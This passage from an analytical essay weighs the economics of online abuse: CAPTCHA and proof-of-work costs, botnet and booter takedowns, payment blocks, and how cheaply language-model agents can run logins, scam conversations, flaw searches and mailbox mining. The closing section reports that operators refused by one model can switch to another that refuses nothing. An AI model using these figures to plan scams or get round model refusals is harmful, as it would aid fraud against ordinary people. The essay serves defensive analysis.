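| "I'm not a robot" checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece | 28–30 seconds | not measured | 5.3 seconds | 96% |
| Rotating or choosing an object | 18–42 seconds | not measured | no figure | no figure |

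If 1,000 people each spend 15 seconds on a picture puzzle, they lose more than four hours in total. That time is worth about $33 at $8 an hour, roughly what Searles and colleagues paid, but a spammer can buy 1,000 solutions for $2.

CAPTCHAs take some people longer than others. Solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. The burden is probably greatest for people who can't see the puzzle and need an audio version. In an earlier study, Bursztein and colleagues found that audio puzzles took 28 seconds on average, and that listeners agreed on the answer only 31% of the time.

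Websites also lose visitors to CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up experiment, Searles and colleagues told half the participants that they would be solving CAPTCHAs and asked the other half to create accounts, with a CAPTCHA after each form. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30%) gave up. The rate was 21% among those told about the CAPTCHAs and 37.5% among those creating accounts. Searles and colleagues report that the second group was 120% more likely to quit, but that figure compares the number of people who quit in each group. The second group's quit rate was about 76% higher.

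About 17% of the people creating accounts left at the first CAPTCHA. For a website that shows only one, that figure is more useful than the quitting rate for ten in a row. Some people may have left because they were tired of filling in forms, and the experiment had no group without CAPTCHAs to check this. A customer who wants to buy something may also be more patient than someone earning a dollar or so for a survey.

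### Software catches up

Searles and colleagues took the software figures from separate studies published between 2014 and 2021, so the comparison with people is indirect. Two of the accuracy figures for people are also misleading. People's accuracy on distorted text rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored, and the 71–85% for the checkbox appears to be the share of people who got through without a picture puzzle. Even so, software was at least as accurate as people on every puzzle with figures for both.

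Language models weaken the advantage that websites had in 2010, when each new puzzle forced attackers to pay for a new program. Ousat and colleagues cite a language-model system that solved 63.5% of reasoning puzzles on average and could adapt to designs it hadn't seen. In another study they cite, models recognised objects well but struggled to count them or find their exact positions. They also cite research finding that solver services' AI systems now rival their human workers.

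If software can solve a new puzzle without being reprogrammed, changing the puzzle no longer raises the attacker's costs much. Making the puzzle harder may mostly inconvenience human users.

### Making the computer pay

Proof of work doesn't take up people's attention. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 as a way to limit spam. Most versions use a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of ones and zeros that looks random, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but there is no practical way to work backwards from a hash to a text that produces it.

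The website sends the visitor's computer a piece of text. The computer adds a number to the text, calculates the hash, and keeps trying new numbers until the hash begins with a required number of zeros, k. Each digit of the hash has an even chance of being zero, so the probability of success on each try is 1/2^k, and

expected number of tries = 2^k

Each additional zero doubles the expected work. A computer that makes a million tries a second needs about one second for 20 zeros, two seconds for 21 and 18 minutes for 30. The website can check the answer by calculating a single hash.

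Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run, including electricity and its Internet connection, and that the spammer wanted another $1 a day in profit. If spammers could charge 0.1 cents per message, as they once had, each computer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. To hold it to that number, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per message.

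Spammers who use infected computers don't pay for the processing, so making it more expensive wouldn't deter them, but a slow puzzle would limit how much each machine could send. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such machines. Cutting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would then mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. With that puzzle, an average worker in the later Storm botnet would have sent about 40 messages in its four hours of spamming, instead of 35,000.

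The same puzzle would have stopped many honest senders. In the first version of their paper, which used slightly different inputs, Laurie and Clayton tested this on one day of email from about 50,000 customers of a British Internet provider. A limit of 250 messages a day would have blocked 1.56% of customers, and the looser economic limit only 0.13%. But many people turn on their computer shortly before they send email, so they can't spread the work over a day. When measured by the hour, the two limits would have affected 13% and 1% of customers, respectively.

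This is a strong argument against making everyone solve the same puzzle for every message, although some of the affected customers ran mailing lists that could have been exempted. Adam Back, who invented the proof-of-work system hashcash, objected that senders could do the work only for their first message to each recipient. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might change the calculation but would add many complications, and that proof of work couldn't be a complete solution by itself.

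Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed giving puzzles only to senders whose messages a filter flagged as suspicious. An honest sender flagged by mistake would lose some computing time, but the message would still arrive.

### Anubis and AI crawlers

Some websites now use a proof-of-work program called Anubis against AI crawlers. It makes a visitor's browser calculate hashes before the site sends the page. Fayolle and colleagues point out that this requires no personal data and no action from the visitor.

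A proof-of-work puzzle short enough for people to tolerate adds very little to the cost of abuse. At Laurie and Clayton's running cost of $1 a day, a computer can solve 86,400 one-second puzzles for $1, or about 1.2 cents per thousand. To cost a crawler as much as a CAPTCHA at $2 per thousand, a puzzle would have to take nearly three minutes. People with slow devices would wait even longer. In 2004, work that took a fast desktop computer ten seconds could take a handheld an hour.

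The better argument for Anubis is that it can stop simple scrapers, which don't run a page's scripts and so never solve the puzzle, however easy it is. To get through, their operators have to write a solver or switch to a real browser. In the earlier scraping example, using a browser raised proxy fees from 40 cents to $10 per thousand pages, an increase far larger than the cost of solving the puzzle. The operator can avoid most of this expense if one solution gives access to many pages.

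Proof of work can also protect a server from overload without making scraping unprofitable. If every page requires solving a new puzzle that takes one second of computation, a crawler that used to request 100 pages a second from one processor can request only one page a second. That would help a site like Read the Docs, whose main complaint was the cost of the traffic. Still, a company with thousands of processors could collect the pages almost as fast as before.

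Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods such as fingerprinting, according to Fayolle and colleagues. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode gives computational puzzles to traffic it finds suspicious, much as Gardner-Stephen proposed for email. This spares most people the wait, but it also lets bots that look trustworthy skip the puzzles.

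## What did takedowns, arrests and payment blocks achieve?

CAPTCHAs and proof of work add work to each visit. Police and companies have also targeted whole operations by disconnecting their servers, arresting their owners or closing their bank accounts.

### Cutting off botnets

In November 2008 two Internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers ran the control servers of several large spam botnets. The world's spam fell by half or more overnight but returned to its old level about four months later. The computers were still infected, so the operators only had to find a new way to reach them. The owners of one botnet, Rustock, briefly got McColo back online through another provider and used the time to move their control channel elsewhere.

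Rustock survived until March 2011, when Microsoft obtained a court order and US marshals seized its control servers from several American hosting companies. Microsoft also blocked the domain names that the infected computers would have tried next. Rustock's owners lost every route to those computers at once, whereas McColo's customers had lost a connection they could replace. Spam fell by about a third, and Rustock never returned.

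Even a thorough takedown may not last if the gang can buy new infections. In January 2021, an international police operation took control of the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and installed other gangs' malware. Police then used the botnet to delete the program from infected computers. Emotet was back ten months later, installed on computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

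The results of more recent operations are harder to judge. In May 2024 American authorities closed 911 S5, a residential-proxy network that had used 19 million Internet addresses (but, as with Torpig, far fewer machines), and police in Singapore arrested its alleged operator. The same month, European and American police began Operation Endgame against programs that install other malware. They seized over 100 servers and 2,000 domain names, and further rounds followed in 2025. These figures measure how much the police removed, but not how much abuse stopped.

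In January 2026 Google took legal action against IPIDEA, another large proxy network, and said it had cut the network's supply of devices by millions. In March KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the United States, Canada and Germany had dismantled the infrastructure of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The four botnets had launched over 300,000 attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Akamai, which took part in the operation, says it also shut down related attack-for-hire services. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

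Seizing the control servers doesn't repair the infected devices. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Aftermath* that millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders took over its control channel. Many routers infected with another program, VPNFilter, were still compromised two years after its disruption. Other attackers can often take over such devices through the same flaws.

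### Attacks for hire

The best evidence on what police action achieves comes from "booters", websites that flood a target with traffic for a subscription that typically costs $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, modelled weekly attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, using records from decoy servers that log such requests. The model allowed for the upward trend, the season and school holidays. Five of the periods when attacks fell well below its prediction matched known events.

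The last column below shows the size of each fall multiplied by its length. For example, a 30% fall lasting ten weeks equals three weeks' worth of attacks avoided.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
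| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, with arrests, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over Mirai, and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Collier and colleagues call the FBI's operation the most effective, but HackForums' decision had a slightly larger effect by the measure in the last column, although nobody seized a server. The forum closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements after its owner had a phone call with an FBI agent, so customers lost the place where they found and compared booters. Police may have caused some of this effect, because authorities in 13 countries acted against booter customers that December and made 34 arrests.

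Closing Webstresser alone had little effect, even though it was the biggest booter of its time, because its customers could go elsewhere. The FBI's operation closed two of the three largest booters and several small ones, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

Court cases had mixed results. The large fall in attacks around the Mirai sentencing coincided with other events that may have disrupted the market. After the vDOS sentence, attacks fell in Britain, France and Russia but showed no significant change in the United States or Germany. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, summarising the research, says the effect of arrests wore off after about two weeks. Arrests may still matter when combined with a seizure, because an operator in custody can't open a replacement site.

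The study was observational, and the researchers looked for explanations only after finding the falls in attacks, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make the link more convincing. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell by 29% in Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The decoys also miss attacks that send traffic directly from a botnet. After March 2019, the booters' own attack counts kept rising while forged-request attacks levelled off, so some of the apparent success may have been booters switching to methods the decoys miss.

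### A few thousand pounds of advertising

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain and the United States, setting each country's count at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the slope of the trend line was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the slope dropped to −0.1 for Britain and rose to 6.8 for the United States. Attacks on Britain stopped growing, but they didn't fall much.

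The vDOS sentence, passed on a British teenager just before the campaign began, is unlikely to explain the six flat months, because the fall in Britain after it lasted only three weeks. The comparison still calls for caution because it rests on one country and one campaign. Vu and colleagues report that similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe later had mixed results.

Growth in Britain resumed within months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly put off new customers, many of whom had believed that booters were more or less legal. If so, the police would have to keep advertising, because each year brings new teenagers who might become customers, but the advertisements were cheap enough for them to do this.

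### The second round of seizures

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose the targets, tracked the effects.

Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same name with a different ending. The new sites received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks recovered in about six weeks.

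Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks at 20–40%, but the results from their four data sources vary more widely. After adjustment for trend and season, attacks fell by 39% and 43% in data from two sets of decoy servers, 16% in a network-security company's data and 13% in the booters' own counters. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, because two of the four sources also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

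The two largest booters, with over half of all self-reported attacks, survived, and new small ones opened. Attacks could therefore recover without the old customers returning to the old sites. The operation left out one booter because its hosting and domain name were both outside the United States, beyond the FBI's reach.

In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domain names from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. All 11 returned, half of them within two days, and the researchers found no clear effect on attacks. The operators had learned from the first round and used American registrars less. Those companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in December, but only 69% of those seized in May.

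The National Crime Agency opened fake booters to make customers distrust the whole market. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly around the December seizures, and then warned the people who had signed up. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that the fear of landing on another police site can itself deter customers. Forum discussions give this some support. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest in them than five years earlier, though in a small number of posts.

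### Three banks

A booter's owner can replace a domain name in an afternoon. Spam researchers looked for something that sellers who advertised through spam would find harder to replace.

For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected 969 million links from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited websites that accounted for 98% of the links and identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The researchers then tried to buy from the shops 120 times. Banks authorised 76 purchases, 56 went through, and 49 orders arrived. The company that issued the researchers' payment cards told them which bank had received each payment.

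Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the shops behind over 95% of the spam advertising these goods. The Azerbaijani bank alone accounted for more than 60%. These are shares of the spam, not of sales, because nobody outside the trade knew how much each shop sold.

The three kinds of goods also appeared in only 38% of the links. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) rightly objected to reports that closing the banks would end spam, because much spam doesn't sell anything directly. Storm, for example, sent fake postcards, which didn't require a bank.

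Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But about 900 accredited companies sold domain names, often for under a dollar each in bulk, so a spammer who lost one supplier could quickly find another. A supplier is a weak point only if many sellers depend on it and it is hard to replace.

### Why a bank account is hard to replace

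When someone pays by card online, the shop's bank requests the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. If the customer disputes the charge and the shop has disappeared, the shop's bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore investigate risky businesses before accepting them, and many refuse to deal with online pharmacies.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the terms for those that do get an account. An ordinary shop may pay less than 2% of each sale in fees, while a high-risk one may pay 10% or more. The bank or payment company also commonly holds back 10% of the high-risk shop's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. With a 180-day hold, a programme that sells $1 million of pills a month could have about $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if the bank closes the account over illegal sales. Opening another account takes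 days or weeks, during which customers can't pay.

Levchenko and colleagues had proposed that American banks refuse payments to the banks known to serve spammers. Instead, brand owners bought counterfeit products from shops, and card networks traced the payments to the shops' banks and told those banks to act or face fines.

### What the complaints achieved

McCoy's team followed 40 programmes selling medicines and software over two years, making 429 successful purchases through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

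Accounts also closed for other reasons, which allows a comparison. The table shows what happened when the researchers next bought from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Medicines, after complaint (32) | Software, after complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
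| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints pushed pharmacy programmes to other banks but didn't stop them from taking payments. Purchases from these programmes were no more likely to fail permanently than purchases from programmes without complaints. Switching banks could still be expensive, because in many cases a programme left more than $1 million behind at its old bank.

The software sellers did worse. Sixteen accounts are too few to prove much, but the sellers' own messages support this. In November 2011, one programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a forum member wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

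McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software maker complained about every seller and then about each new account they opened, so banks had no reason to take those sellers on. The pharmacies were richer and more numerous, and the complaints against them were less thorough but still hurt. One affiliate wrote, "Visa is burning us with napalm."

Sellers adapted in ways that lost them customers. Some pharmacies began phoning new customers or demanding photo identification, because an investigator has to complete a purchase to identify the bank. An affiliate of one such programme said that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code when the study began, but only about 30% did in its last two months.

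Two programmes selling counterfeit software kept their bank accounts by removing the products of the company that complained and continuing to sell other companies' software. This worked because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it.

### Did cryptocurrency remove the weak point?

For shops that sell to the public, cryptocurrency was a poor substitute for card payments, at least at first, because customers could go to another shop that took cards. One large online pharmacy had received over 95% of its income through card networks. When software sellers lost their card accounts, some tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that this failed.

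Booters' customers were more determined, but booters lost customers too. PayPal closed many booters' accounts, and a study cited by Collier and colleagues found that only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) also concluded that payment blocks limited what booters could do and made accepting payments riskier. However, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators, and the booter business as a whole survived. By the time of the 2022 seizures, booters had moved to cryptocurrency, and the market recovered within weeks of losing 48 of them.

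Cryptocurrency probably helps criminals avoid payment blocks most when they buy from one another. An operator who needs proxies or fake accounts every week has more reason to learn to use it than a customer buying pills once. Payment blocks are therefore likely to work better against sales to consumers than against the operators' suppliers. Cryptocurrency doesn't help a fraudster paid by an advertising network, because the network decides whether and how to pay.

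### Displacement or higher costs?

Attack counts recovered after every seizure of booters, and the effect of the 2022 operation lasted no longer than that of the smaller one in 2018. This supports the view that takedowns only move abuse around. Evidence about the sellers supports another view, that repeated disruption makes abuse more expensive and drives out the less committed. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never returned, and those that did lost most of their visitors.

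Both can be true of the same market. Paying the fixed cost again changes little for a business that earns far more than it costs to rebuild. Installing malware on as many computers as Torpig had infected would have cost at most $33,000 in 2010. Storm's spammers may have kept about $146,000 a month from pharmacy sales. A botnet with that income could pay the installation cost every two years with less than 1% of its earnings. Paying it every month would take up to 23%, before counting the sales lost in between. So how often the police act matters as much as how much they seize each time.

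Costs may not rise "for good". Google (2015) says it made Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how sellers registered them in bulk. If Google means the effect of restricting free Internet phone numbers, the increase mostly reversed the price fall those numbers had caused. The effect of Twitter's purge of bought accounts had also begun to wear off within two weeks.

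The software sellers' collapse is the strongest evidence of lasting damage, though McCoy's data end in 2012, less than a year after the collapse began. The collapse required a company willing to pursue every seller and every new account, and most victims of bot farms have neither the money nor the legal standing to do that.

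## Where would language-model agents make abuse cheaper?

Takedowns and payment blocks make abuse more expensive, while language-model agents could make it cheaper for some kinds of work. An agent might lower the cost of an attempt (c) or the fixed cost (F) in the profit condition, or raise the conversion rate (p) or the value of a success (v). But for simple tasks that an operator repeats millions of times, using an agent raises c.

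### A million logins

An agent uses a website much as a person does. It reads the page, uses a language model to choose the next action, takes that action, and reads the page again. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, so every reading costs money. A script avoids this cost because it already contains the steps and doesn't need a model.

In a test of login pages, Ousat and colleagues found that one agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini used an average of 31,857 tokens and 77 seconds per login. At that rate, a million logins would take about 32 billion tokens and 21,400 machine-hours. Putting a price on this requires some assumptions:

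- 95% of the tokens are input (text the model reads) and 5% are output (text it writes). The researchers don't give the split.
- A computer costs $1 a day, the upper figure that Laurie and Clayton used in 2004, and runs one agent at a time.
- A script completes one login per second on the same computer.
- One login in 200 (0.5%) opens an account, so a million logins open 5,000.
- Passwords, proxies and everything else cost $3,000 per million logins, in line with myNetWatchman's $300 campaign of 100,000 attempts.

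LM Market Cap's *openai api pricing* lists GPT-4o-mini at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. It lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, at 3.9 and 18 cents. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists the newer GPT-6 Luna at 10 and 50 cents in October 2026. The hosting company Doubleword charges 9 and 18 cents for V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

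| Method | Computing per million logins | Computing per opened account | All costs per opened account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain script | $12 | $0.002 | $0.60 |
| Agent, free tokens | $890 | $0.18 | $0.78 |
| Agent, gpt-oss-120b | $2,360 | $0.47 | $1.07 |
| Agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash | $3,900 | $0.78 | $1.38 |
| Agent, GPT-6 Luna | $4,710 | $0.94 | $1.54 |
| Agent, GPT-4o-mini | $6,390 | $1.28 | $1.88 |

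At Luna's price, the agent's computing costs about 400 times as much as the script's. If accounts sell for $3.25, every method in the table makes money, but the script makes the most. The agent also needs a better password list to break even, because its success rate must reach 0.24%, compared with 0.09% for the script. A list that opens 0.15% of accounts would therefore be profitable with a script but not with an agent.

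The table probably understates the agent's cost, because it leaves out the extra data that a browser downloads. At the proxy price in the scraping example, loading one full page per login would add about $1.90 to the cost of each opened account. With Luna, the total would be about $3.45, more than the account sells for.

Other combinations of agent and model in the same test used 6,390 to 77,416 tokens and took 56 to 206 seconds. At Luna's prices, they would cost $2,400 to $10,500 per million logins.

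Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and an agent sends the same instructions at every step. Luna's rate for such text is a tenth of its normal input price, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists an off-peak rate of 0.7 cents per million tokens for such text on V4 Flash. If 80% of the input qualified for the discount, Luna's token bill would fall from $3,800 to about $1,600 per million logins, before any charge for storing the text. The agent would still cost about 200 times as much as the script.

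An agent doesn't make a stolen password any more likely to be correct, so it can raise p only by getting past a defence that stops the script. At Luna's price, and ignoring the extra proxy data, it would have to get into about 6,450 accounts per million login attempts to earn as much as a script that gets into 5,000.

### Work that people used to do

Paid workers are a better comparison for tasks that a script can't do well. The table uses two wages: 36 cents an hour, from Krebs's 2012 estimate of the most a CAPTCHA solver could earn, and the $8 an hour that researchers paid online participants. The assumed working times are 20 seconds for a login, ten minutes for a scam conversation and one minute for a social media post.

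| Task | Script | Model or agent | Worker at $0.36 an hour | Worker at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logins | $0.01 | $4.70 | $2 | $44 |
| 1,000 short scam conversations | not practical | under $5 | $60 | $1,330 |
| A post a day for 31 days on 1,000 accounts | repeats itself | $6 | $190 | $4,130 |

For logins, an agent costs more than the cheapest workers. For writing, it costs far less than anyone.

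The last row matters to account merchants, who in 2013 kept Twitter accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them. Each post in the example uses 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and a script publishes it. At Luna's prices, a month of posts costs about half a cent per account. If an agent also opened the website and published each post, the month would cost about 15 cents per account, several times the four cents a Twitter account sold for.

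The conversation figure comes from an experiment in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026). Ten current models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance. The seller could ask for $70, or for $35 before delivery and $35 after. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn.

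Running both sides cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. With four of the cheaper models, the seller's side cost less than half a cent per payment. A real scam would also need a marketplace account and a way to collect the money.

The experiment can't show how many people would pay, because the buyers were instructed to want the furniture. But the cost is so low that a scammer can profit even if very few do. If a conversation takes $5 of a worker's time and a victim pays $35, the scammer breaks even when one target in seven pays. At half a cent per conversation, one in 7,000 is enough. Real people probably take more persuading, but even if that made each conversation ten times as expensive, the scammer would need only one in 700.

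People currently do much of this work. Squire cites a United Nations estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams.

### Letting the agent write the script

An operator can have an agent work out how a website functions and write a script, which then runs millions of times without the agent. The agent's cost becomes part of F, and c stays as low as before.

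If writing a script takes a million tokens, it costs about 12 cents with Luna, or $6 with a model 50 times as expensive. Using an agent to log in costs about half a cent each time, so even the $6 script is cheaper after about 1,300 logins.

The same method works for repairs. The scraping company in the earlier example had to fix 500 scripts a year because the shops kept changing their pages. If each repair takes a programmer an hour at $30 an hour, the repairs cost $15,000 a year. An agent's repairs, at 12 cents to $6 each, would cost between $60 and $3,000 a year. Somebody would still have to check them for mistakes.

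Mistakes matter less to a criminal than to most businesses. A bank, for example, couldn't accept a 10% error rate in its payments. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that if 10% of attacks fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential income.

For popular websites, the saving in F is small, because operators can already buy a ready-made kit and share its cost with thousands of other customers. An agent helps more with a site without a kit. At a small shop, for example, 100,000 login attempts might cost $300 and open 100 accounts worth $325. Paying a programmer $60 for a custom script would turn the $25 profit into a $35 loss. With a $6 script from an agent, the operator would still make $19.

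### Who is worth pursuing?

Cheap conversation also changes which people a scammer bothers with. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts from a population in which a share d would pay if a scammer pursued them. Pursuing someone costs C, and each person who pays brings a net gain of G. Pursuing everybody is profitable when

d > C/(G + C)

This is the same as the profit condition for a large operation, in different notation, because G + C is the value of a success before costs. If one person in 100 would pay, the net gain from each person who pays has to be more than 99 times the cost of pursuing someone.

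When that condition fails, the scammer has to be selective. In the "Nigerian prince" scam, most of the work is answering replies, and the scammer wastes the most effort on people who correspond at length but become suspicious just before paying. Herley argues that an absurd story helps avoid this, because most people who would eventually see through the scam never reply. On one website that collected such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

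Suppose the scammer can roughly rank people by how promising they look. Let t be the share of potential victims the scammer pursues, and f the share of everyone else. The average return per person in the population is

d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

Going further down the ranking raises both t and f, but it brings in fewer and fewer victims for each person pursued in vain. The scammer should stop when the next increase in t, divided by the increase in f that comes with it, has fallen to

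((1 − d)/d)·(C/G)

If C falls, this threshold falls too, and the scammer can profitably go further down the list. The table applies the rule to a million people, of whom 10,000 would pay. It assumes the scammer can pick the better prospect out of a random pair 90% of the time. The percentages in the first two rows come from Herley's example curve, and the last row extends the calculation.

| Gain divided by cost | Potential victims pursued | Other people pursued |
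|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,400 (34%) | 12,900 (1.3%) |
| 99 | 8,200 (82%) | 180,000 (18%) |
| 900 | 9,800 (98%) | 616,000 (62%) |

If conversation costs scammers a hundredth as much, the number of victims nearly triples, and the number of people they pursue without success grows almost 50-fold. Most people would therefore notice more scam messages. The messages would also be more believable, because a scammer who can afford to talk to doubters has less reason to put them off with a ridiculous story.

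Lower costs also make it easier to start scamming. With a one in 1,000 chance of success, a scammer has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts. At $20 per attempt, as in Herley's example, those failures would cost $20,000 and ruin many newcomers. At two cents per attempt, they would cost $20, and the scammer could use them to learn which targets to avoid.

Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails is plausible but poorly tested. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that the paper has no data on which emails persuade people to pay. Beginners may copy a familiar format, while a few scammers with better stories earn most of the money. This objection weakens Herley's explanation of the wording more than his arithmetic, which holds for any scam in which pursuing a target costs money.

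### Small targets

In Herley's model, needing different scams for different targets protects people. Suppose one scam could reach every potential victim, and 34% of them are worth pursuing. If those people instead fell into 20 groups that each needed a different scam, each scam would have a twentieth as many potential victims. That would cut d by a factor of 20, and the scammer would pursue only about 2%. If C also fell by a factor of 20, the stopping point would return almost exactly to where it started, and the protection would disappear.

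Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about software, where finding a flaw is a fixed cost. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software and overlook programs with few users, even poorly secured ones.

To test whether a model could change this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19 of these by hand, including three serious ones. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. If an attacker earned ten cents per user, a flaw that cost $90 to find would pay for itself at 900 users, while one that took $1,000 of human work would need 10,000.

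In 2025 Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Their model cost about $3 per million input tokens, and Luna costs 10 cents, so processing the same input would cost about $9 instead of $270. That comparison assumes Luna would find the same flaws. Even if it did, somebody would have to confirm them and turn them into working attacks, which the model in the 2025 study couldn't do.

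Models can also raise v by finding more to sell in what an attacker has already stolen. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its matches were wrong. Language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The researchers calculated that language models were worth the extra money if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

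The conventional tool also did much worse in some languages other than English. On a smaller set of documents, it found roughly 330 passwords in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the model's results hardly changed between languages. People who were accidentally protected because the old tools handled their language badly may therefore lose some of that protection.

A more capable model inferred from the emails that one employee was having an affair, which an attacker could use for blackmail. Searching the whole collection this way cost several thousand dollars, or at least $13 per person if "several thousand" means $2,000 or more. Most ordinary mailboxes would not earn an attacker enough to cover that cost.

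Simple searches are already much cheaper. They don't need an immediate answer, so an operator can use OpenAI's half-price rate for delayed work. At that rate, Luna's input price is a third of GPT-4o-mini's normal price, which would bring the password search down to roughly 13 to 22 cents per mailbox.

Searching accounts that are already open is a much better use of a model than trying passwords. In the login example, a script tries a million passwords and opens 5,000 accounts, so the attacker pays for 5,000 searches instead of a million attempts. At 20 cents each, the searches cost $1,000, which the attacker recovers if one account in 16 contains something worth another $3.25.

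### Free computing and refusals

Stolen access to a model can reduce the token price to zero, much as infected computers let Storm's owners send email almost for free. But an agent that takes 77 seconds per login can make only about 1,100 attempts a day on one computer, compared with 86,400 for a script that makes one per second. An operator who uses stolen access for logins also gives up the money they could make by selling it.

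The devices in an ordinary botnet are poorly suited to running a capable model. Doubleword lists V4 Flash at 284 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at half a byte each, they would need 142 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home router or television box has. Those devices can still relay an agent's traffic while the model runs elsewhere.

Model providers can refuse requests, but an operator can switch to another model. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had each model attempt 39 hacking puzzles three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none and solved 76% to 86% of the puzzles, depending on the budget, at $1.03 to $1.45 per solution. Real targets are messier than these puzzles, but the prices show that an operator refused by one model doesn't have to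 pay much more to use another.

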